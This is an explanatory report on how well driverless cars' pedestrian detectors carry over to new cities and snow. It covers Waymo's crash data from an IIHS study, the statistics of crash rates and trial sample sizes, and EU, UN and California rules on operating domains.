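The company builds one system for every city, so the software used in foggy San Francisco also drives in snowy Denver. The detector that Sun and colleagues trained on both San Francisco and the suburbs gives this approach some support. But it detected San Francisco's pedestrians slightly less well than the detector trained only on that city, so a company that adds snowy recordings should also check its scores in the cities it already serves.

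Waymo's account describes testing and data collection but not detection performance. The account shows that the company treats snow as a separate problem that needs its own data. It gives no pedestrian miss rate for any city and no count of the people its cars met in snow. It also does not compare the detector before and after training on winter recordings, so readers cannot tell how many more pedestrians the cars would have missed without those data. Waymo says it will limit when its cars operate according to local conditions, but does not say how much snow would stop them.

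Operating limits matter because a vehicle that stops running whenever its sensors fail can have a clean crash record and still be unable to drive through a Denver winter. In an earlier trial in 2019, Denver's transit agency tested a driverless shuttle on a fixed loop between commuter rail stations. *Self-driving cars face a cloudy future* (Physics Today, 2019) reports that the shuttle's sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain, disrupting the service. The trial is weak evidence about Waymo's current cars, which have heated sensors with automatic cleaning.

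### Pedestrian crashes in federal reports

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In a July 2026 preprint for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, Teoh and colleagues examined reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents away from public roads and other unsuitable cases, which left 736 crashes of vehicles that can drive without human supervision within set conditions. Companies must report even very light contact, so to allow a comparison with police records of human drivers, the team read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police. They counted 159 such crashes, including those they classed as "maybe".

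Pedestrians were involved in 39 of the 736 crashes and in 6 of the 159. The automated vehicle struck the pedestrian in only two of those six. In the other four, the pedestrian struck the vehicle or another vehicle was involved, so even a serious pedestrian crash does not necessarily mean that the automated vehicle failed to detect the pedestrian.

Three of the six crashes involved cars without a human driver, one from Waymo and two from Cruise, which ended its driverless service in 2023. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Waymo had one pedestrian crash in about 50 million driverless miles, or 0.02 per million miles, compared with 0.084 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio is 0.24 (95% interval 0.03 to 1.69). Waymo also had three crashes with cyclists, for a ratio of 1.19 (95% interval 0.38 to 3.69). Both intervals include 1, so the data are not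 enough to conclude that Waymo's crash rate is lower than human drivers' for pedestrians or higher for cyclists.

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 4.2 pedestrian crashes over that distance, with about an 8% chance of one or none. The result is encouraging but much weaker than the finding for crashes of all kinds, where Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' and the interval excluded 1 by a wide margin. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, limited the general safety claim to driving "on a limited scale".

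Investigations can reveal more than counts, because investigators may obtain the vehicle's recordings. Teoh and colleagues mention three cases. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues describe the cases only briefly and do not attribute any of them to a detector in an unfamiliar city. CBT News also mentions several recent Waymo recalls and federal scrutiny of specific incidents. A recall notice would be good evidence of transfer loss if it identified people the detector had missed and showed that the same software detected similar people elsewhere. Without that detail, the cause could equally be a wrong prediction of where someone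 would walk, or late braking for a person the car had detected.

### Why crash counts answer slowly

Suppose a fleet has two pedestrian crashes in its first 10 million miles in a new city, a rate of 0.2 per million. If crashes are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The lower end of the 95% interval is the expected number at which two or more crashes would have only a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the number at which two or fewer would:

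$$1-e^{-\mu_L}(1+\mu_L)=0.025,\qquad e^{-\mu_U}\left(1+\mu_U+\frac{\mu_U^2}{2}\right)=0.025$$

The solutions are 0.24 and 7.22 crashes, or about 0.02 and 0.72 per million miles. The fleet's true rate could be anywhere from less than a third of the human average of 0.084 to more than eight times that average.

More driving narrows the interval, but slowly. Suppose that Waymo's true rate of pedestrian crashes in its existing cities is 0.02 per million miles, and that weaker detection doubles that rate in a new city. Over 600 million miles, Waymo would expect 12 crashes at the old rate and 24 at the new one. If it treats 20 or more crashes as a warning, it has about an 82% chance of noticing the doubling and about a 2% chance of a false alarm. A fleet that drove as many miles each year as Waymo's Phoenix fleet did in 2024 would take almost 29 years to reach 600 million.

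Safety in snow is even harder to judge from crash records. If a fleet drove 50,000 miles in snow without hitting a pedestrian, the upper limit on its pedestrian crash rate, with 95% confidence, would be 60 per million miles, about 700 times the human average in the IIHS data. The fleet's detector could be much worse in snow and the fleet could still drive that far without hitting a pedestrian.

Testing with a human at the wheel produces even less usable data. Waymo publishes mileage only for cars without a human driver, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for supervised testing. A safety driver may also brake for a pedestrian the software has missed, which prevents the crash that would have revealed the failure. NHTSA also raised its threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, just as Waymo was expanding into colder cities. A simple comparison of crash counts before and after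 that date would mix the change in reporting with any change in safety.

### Comparing Phoenix with San Francisco

Teoh and colleagues do not break down pedestrian crashes by city, and Waymo's single case would be too little data to compare cities. Their city figures cover every type of crash that a person would probably report to police. The table adds 95% intervals, calculated from the crash counts as above.

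| City | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |

Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. This difference is weak evidence that its cars cope less well with a dense city, because the two human rates are not equivalent. Arizona drivers must report crashes that cause more than $300 in damage, compared with $1,000 in California, which probably adds minor crashes to the human rate in Phoenix. The human rate for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

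Injury crash rates depend less on those damage thresholds. Waymo's rate was about 81% below the human rate in Phoenix, based on seven crashes, and 76% below it in San Francisco, based on five, so the apparent disadvantage in the denser city almost disappears. Waymo's overall crash rate was 1.42 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 2.40, so the difference could be due to chance.

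Most of these crashes also have little to do with missed objects. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. If another driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi, the crash counts in the table, although the robotaxi's detector may have worked perfectly.

The number of pedestrians hit per mile depends on how crowded the streets are as well as how well the car performs. A car that handled each encounter equally well in San Francisco and in a much less crowded city could still hit more people per mile in San Francisco. A rate per pedestrian encountered would separate crowding from performance, but the company would have to count everyone its cars pass, including people the detector missed at the time.

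The study contains almost nothing about winter. All four cities are warm, and two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads and the rest on dry ones. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later.

### How a weaker detector can avoid crashes

A car can compensate for poor detection by driving more slowly. Suppose snow reduces the distance at which a car first detects a pedestrian to 20 m, and that the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 2.5 m/s² on the slippery road. From 40 km/h it needs about 30 m to stop and could hit the pedestrian, but from 25 km/h it needs only 13 m and would stop with 7 m to spare. A car driven at the lower speed is therefore less likely to have a crash on its record, even though its detector is just as poor.

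Waymo says its cars slow down when they detect lower traction. Steven Waslander, who heads the Toronto group that helped create CADC, told AutoTrader.ca that cars detect objects at a somewhat shorter range in such conditions, and that human drivers slow down for the same reason (*AI is pushing autonomous driving tech to new heights*, 2025). Slowing down is sensible, but it means the crash rate could stay the same even if the detector missed more pedestrians. A slower car also has more time to detect someone it missed at first, but this helps only if the detector does not keep missing them.

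The types of road matter too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may simply have spent more time on such roads, but checking this would require mileage by speed limit, which is not available for either group.

When operators keep their vehicles off the road in bad weather, their crash records leave out the most difficult cases. Suppose a fleet uses the earlier hypothetical detector, which misses 8% of pedestrians on dry streets and 30% in snow. If the operator parks the fleet whenever it snows, the crash statistics reflect only the 8% miss rate. The fleet may be safe within those limits, but its record is not evidence that it could operate safely without them. As an operator relaxes its weather limits, its past crash rate is therefore likely to become a poorer guide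 to future safety.

Extra sensors can also hide a decline in one detector. Suppose a camera detector misses 10% of pedestrians and a lidar detector independently misses 5%. If the car brakes when either detects someone, it misses 0.5%. In a new city with unfamiliar clothing, the camera might miss 20%, but if the lidar still misses 5%, the combined rate rises only to 1%. If heavy snow caused the camera to miss 40% and the lidar 30%, the combined rate would rise to 12%, or more if snow on the car blocked both views of the same person. An operator that logs each detector's misses separately could notice the camera's decline in the new city before snow raises the combined rate.

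## Testing a detector before it enters a new city

A company can measure how many pedestrians its detector misses in a new city without waiting for crashes. People drive its sensor-equipped cars there, annotators label every pedestrian in the recordings, and engineers run the detector on the same recordings. The detector doesn't control the cars during the test, so its mistakes endanger nobody. Developers already make recordings like these for training.

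### Choosing streets, seasons and conditions

A trial starts from the system's operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU approval of driverless systems, defines the domain as the conditions a system is designed for, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. A company might specify the central districts of a cold city, at any hour, in rain and light snow, at up to 40 km/h. Specifying only "urban roads" would be too vague to show which streets and weather the trial had to include.

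Country borders, which Ullrich and colleagues treat as the logical boundary between driving environments, suit traffic law but are too coarse for pedestrian detection. San Francisco and the Phoenix suburbs are in the same country, yet the Waymo recordings contain several times as many pedestrians per frame in San Francisco.

The company then divides the domain by the conditions that could change the miss rate. One possible division is:

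| Condition | Groups |
|---|---|
| Crowding | Fewer than 5, 5 to 20, or more than 20 people in view |
| Light | Day or dark |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog or snow |
| Season | Summer or winter clothing |
| Distance | Under 15 m, 15 to 30 m, or over 30 m |
| Occlusion | Mostly visible, partly hidden or mostly hidden |

These make 432 combinations, far too many to test separately. Distance and occlusion need little extra driving, because the same pedestrian appears at several distances as the car approaches. Even so, the company has to choose in advance the few combinations that matter most, such as crowded streets in snow after dark.

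Rare conditions should be overrepresented in the recordings. If 15% of the year's encounters with pedestrians happen in snow, the company might make a third of its drives in snow to get a usable estimate. It then reports the snow result separately and gives it a weight of 15% in the overall rate.

The test streets must not appear in the training data, which in practice means setting aside whole districts. When Poh and colleagues did this for their four cities, Las Vegas's share of the test scenes rose from 33.5% to 55.6%, because setting aside a district moves every scene recorded there into the test set. A company that reserves a single district could likewise end up testing mostly on office streets. Reserving several smaller districts of different kinds would be safer, with a gap between training and test areas so that cars do not record the same junction from both.

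### Labels, thresholds and encounters

Annotators should follow the source site's labelling rules. They can use a separate label for local cases that the rules leave out, such as people riding in a cycle rickshaw.

Annotators should work without seeing the detector's boxes, since a person the detector missed is easy to overlook on a screen full of boxes. Lidar scans and later video frames can help them find people who are hard to see. In heavy snow, the team may also need a roadside camera to label pedestrians hidden from every sensor on the car.

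Before running the detector on the test recordings, engineers fix its confidence threshold and its limit for suppressing overlapping boxes. LAMR cannot replace this step because its thresholds come from the test data. If the new city is more crowded and needs a different threshold, engineers can choose one using local recordings from streets not in the test recordings. They should also report false alarms per hour of driving at these settings.

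The trial also needs a definition of an encounter. One option is to count an encounter for each pedestrian who comes within 3 m of the car's path, starting when the car is 50 m away and ending when it has passed. The detector misses the encounter if it has not found the person by the time the car is within its stopping distance of them, or if it loses them for a full second after that. In the earlier slippery-road example, the stopping distance from 40 km/h was about 30 m. This measure counts long gaps in detection, which a frame-by-frame miss rate can hide.

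Finally, engineers compare the imported detector with a local baseline, a detector trained on the same number of pedestrians from the new city. If the two miss the same number of encounters, local training data will probably not help much, and the company would do better to improve the sensors or the network, or to lower the car's speed.

### How many pedestrians a trial needs

Suppose a company knows its detector misses about 5% of encounters at home and wants to notice if the rate is 8% in the new city. For two miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent pedestrians needed at each site is approximately

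$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.05 and 0.08, the formula gives about 1,060 pedestrians per site.

Counting frames instead of people makes the sample look much larger than it is. If each person appears in *m* frames and the correlation between misses of the same person is *ρ*, the number of frames must grow by the factor

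$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the trial needs about 5,800 frames of 580 people at each site. Ten frames of one person are worth 1.8 independent frames, and a hundred frames would be worth only 2.0, so extra money is better spent on recording new people. The 580 people are enough only to compare the average miss rate per frame. To compare missed encounters, the company still needs about 1,060 people per site.

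A trial comparing the imported and local detectors can use fewer pedestrians because both run on the same ones. If the imported detector misses 8% of pedestrians, the local one misses 5%, and both miss the same 4%, about 430 pedestrians are enough to distinguish them. The number needed depends on how much their misses overlap. If the misses were independent, the trial would need about 1,060 pedestrians.

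A trial in which the detector misses nobody still leaves some uncertainty about its true miss rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 3,000 independent encounters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The company could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. One miss would raise that limit to 0.16%. But these limits apply to the overall mix of encounters. If only 60 of the 3,000 people carried umbrellas, the limit for people with umbrellas would be 4.9%, even with no misses.

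Testing several groups separately requires more pedestrians in each group. With eight groups and no real differences, the chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level is about 34%, if the groups are independent. Dividing the 5% among the eight comparisons keeps that chance at or below 5%, but raises the number needed in each group to about 1,720 pedestrians per site.

### Resampling whole drives

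Pedestrians on the same drive are not fully independent either, because they share the same light, wet road and perhaps a smear on the lens. If a drive passes 50 pedestrians and the correlation between the detector's misses is only 0.02, the trial needs almost twice as many pedestrians, about 2,100 from 42 drives.

A bootstrap over whole drives accounts for this without an estimate of the correlation. For a trial of 42 drives, a program draws 42 at random, allowing the same drive to come up more than once, and calculates the miss rate for all the people in them. It repeats this many times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the uncertainty interval. Poh and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions, and for the difference between two models they drew the same drives for both.

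Resampling individual frames treats neighbouring frames as independent evidence and gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. Resampling whole drives instead does not help much if there are only a few of them. An interval calculated from five snowy drives on one afternoon is a poor guide to how the detector will perform during the rest of the winter.

### How a trial can mislead

The hypothetical detector described earlier misses 8% of pedestrians on dry streets and 30% in snow. A trial in July would give a miss rate of 8%. If 15% of the year's encounters happen in snow and the rest on dry streets, the annual rate is 0.85 × 8% + 0.15 × 30%, or 11.3%. Recording ten times as many people in July would make the 8% estimate more precise but no closer to the annual rate.

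An average can also hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 2% of encounters and the detector misses 40% of them but only 3% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is 3.7%, which would satisfy a company with a 5% limit. A random sample of 1,060 pedestrians would include about 21 wheelchair users, too few for a precise estimate, so the company would have to seek out more or invite volunteers. The same applies to children, whose small size and sudden movements make a late detection more dangerous.

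Testing on streets that appear in the training data can hide outright failures, as Poh and colleagues found for planning. On the same test scenes, DiffusionDrive scored zero on 5.4% when its training data covered those streets and on 10.6% when they did not. Its average score on the remaining scenes differed by only 1.4 points. Pedestrian detection may depend less on memory, but testing on new streets makes it unnecessary to know how much. Removing the overlapping scenes afterwards is a poor substitute, because very few would remain in the usual NAVSIM split.

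The training data for the local baseline must also leave out the test streets. If engineers repeatedly adjust a detector and retest it on the same recordings, they gradually fit it to those streets, so a final check needs streets that nobody has used for tuning.

### Monitoring and restricting operation

The trial's results apply to the conditions it covered, so the car needs a way to detect when it is outside them. Ullrich and colleagues argue that developers have to keep looking throughout a product's life for conditions that trigger failures, since no dataset is complete. A car can monitor temperature, rainfall, light, the number of laser pulses that return, and disagreement between its camera and lidar. Crowding is harder to monitor because a detector that misses people also undercounts the crowd. Pedestrian counts from the city or a calendar of matches and festivals would provide an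 independent warning.

Such a monitor has to balance false alarms against delay. If it checks conditions once a minute and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a car that runs for ten hours a day will have about six a day. Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them if the errors were independent. But in real snow, a car at 30 km/h would then travel at least a kilometre after the first alarm before responding.

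To find unfamiliar types of pedestrian that the detector misses on clear days, which weather monitoring cannot reveal, the company can label random samples of the fleet's recordings, including stretches where the detector found nobody. If it selects only moments when the detector was uncertain or the car braked hard, it will miss people whom the software confidently treated as background. Samples from each season can show whether the trial's results still hold. The detector needs to be tested again after a software update, even if the city has not changed.

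The company can also restrict service to the conditions in which the detector performed well. In the July example, suspending service in snow would remove 15% of encounters but 40% of misses. Other options are a lower speed limit, a smaller area or daytime-only operation. These restrictions work only if the car can detect the condition and stop safely when it begins during a trip. If snow starts suddenly and the whole fleet stops at once, the cars could block roads, so the company has to plan where they will go.

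### What standards and laws require about place

Several technical standards call for developers to consider where a vehicle will operate. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that occur when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough for the situation, such as when a detector misses someone in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training and test data. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its operational design domain. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Under these standards, developers must justify their own choices of how many pedestrians to record in a new city and what miss rate to accept. Ullrich and colleagues think the approach in ISO 21448 needs rethinking for systems that learn from data.

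The EU's AI Act addresses geography more directly. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires datasets for high-risk AI to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as the intended purpose requires, to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. They can combine datasets to meet the representativeness requirement, so a company could add local recordings to a larger foreign collection.

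The data rules in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains that an AI safety component counts as high-risk if it needs third-party approval under vehicle law, but that only some of the Act's provisions apply to it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, restates that limit, and Article 10 is not one of the provisions that apply. The data rules still affect vehicles indirectly, because the provision on the European Commission's *Article 109* page requires the Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain later rules on vehicle safety.

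The Omnibus also lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles, to check whether the AI meets requirements that include those in Article 10. The developer and the authority must agree on a test plan. A local pedestrian trial would fit such a plan well, but member states don't have to allow these tests.

For now, the European Commission's 2022 regulation is more important for driverless cars in the EU. It requires the system to recognise the limits of its operational design domain, including rain, snow, fog, light, road type and, where applicable, geographical area. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention pedestrian density. When the car reaches a limit, it must stop safely. The manufacturer sets the limits, which can exclude driving in snow, and the criteria for acceptable risk within them. Approval does not settle where a car may operate, because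 member states can still regulate local services.

The regulation's definition of operational safety includes missed detections, but the car must record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and safe stops. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes without incident, it does not have to record the failure. The company would find such a failure only by labelling its own recordings.

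A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), comes closer to a detection test, but only for automated parking. The manufacturer states the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. Testers place an object of that size in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop for it each time. The approval authority may add conditions and could, for instance, ask for a child-sized dummy in a winter coat, but the amendment does not require this.

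New UN rules will probably influence the next EU ones. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a package for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU will probably add it to its approval system soon afterwards, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The post also describes audits that check whether a manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

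The other part is a global technical regulation. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), its draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic context. Traffic context could cover crowding, which the EU list leaves out. *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, adds that manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles in service. For the UN Regulation, an EU explanatory note in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) links the authority's own test scenarios to the operational design domain and the safety case. A manufacturer may therefore face few questions about pedestrians in snow unless its operational design domain includes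 snow, in which case it should expect to show evidence.

In the United States, states issue their own permits. California's 2018 deployment rules required a manufacturer to name the operational design domain and certify that its cars could not drive themselves outside it. The application also had to list any common conditions, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, in which the cars could not operate reliably. The manufacturer had to certify that its own testing showed the cars were safe to deploy, but the rules set no pedestrian miss rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a broad revision in April 2025, so applicants now need to check which version is in force.
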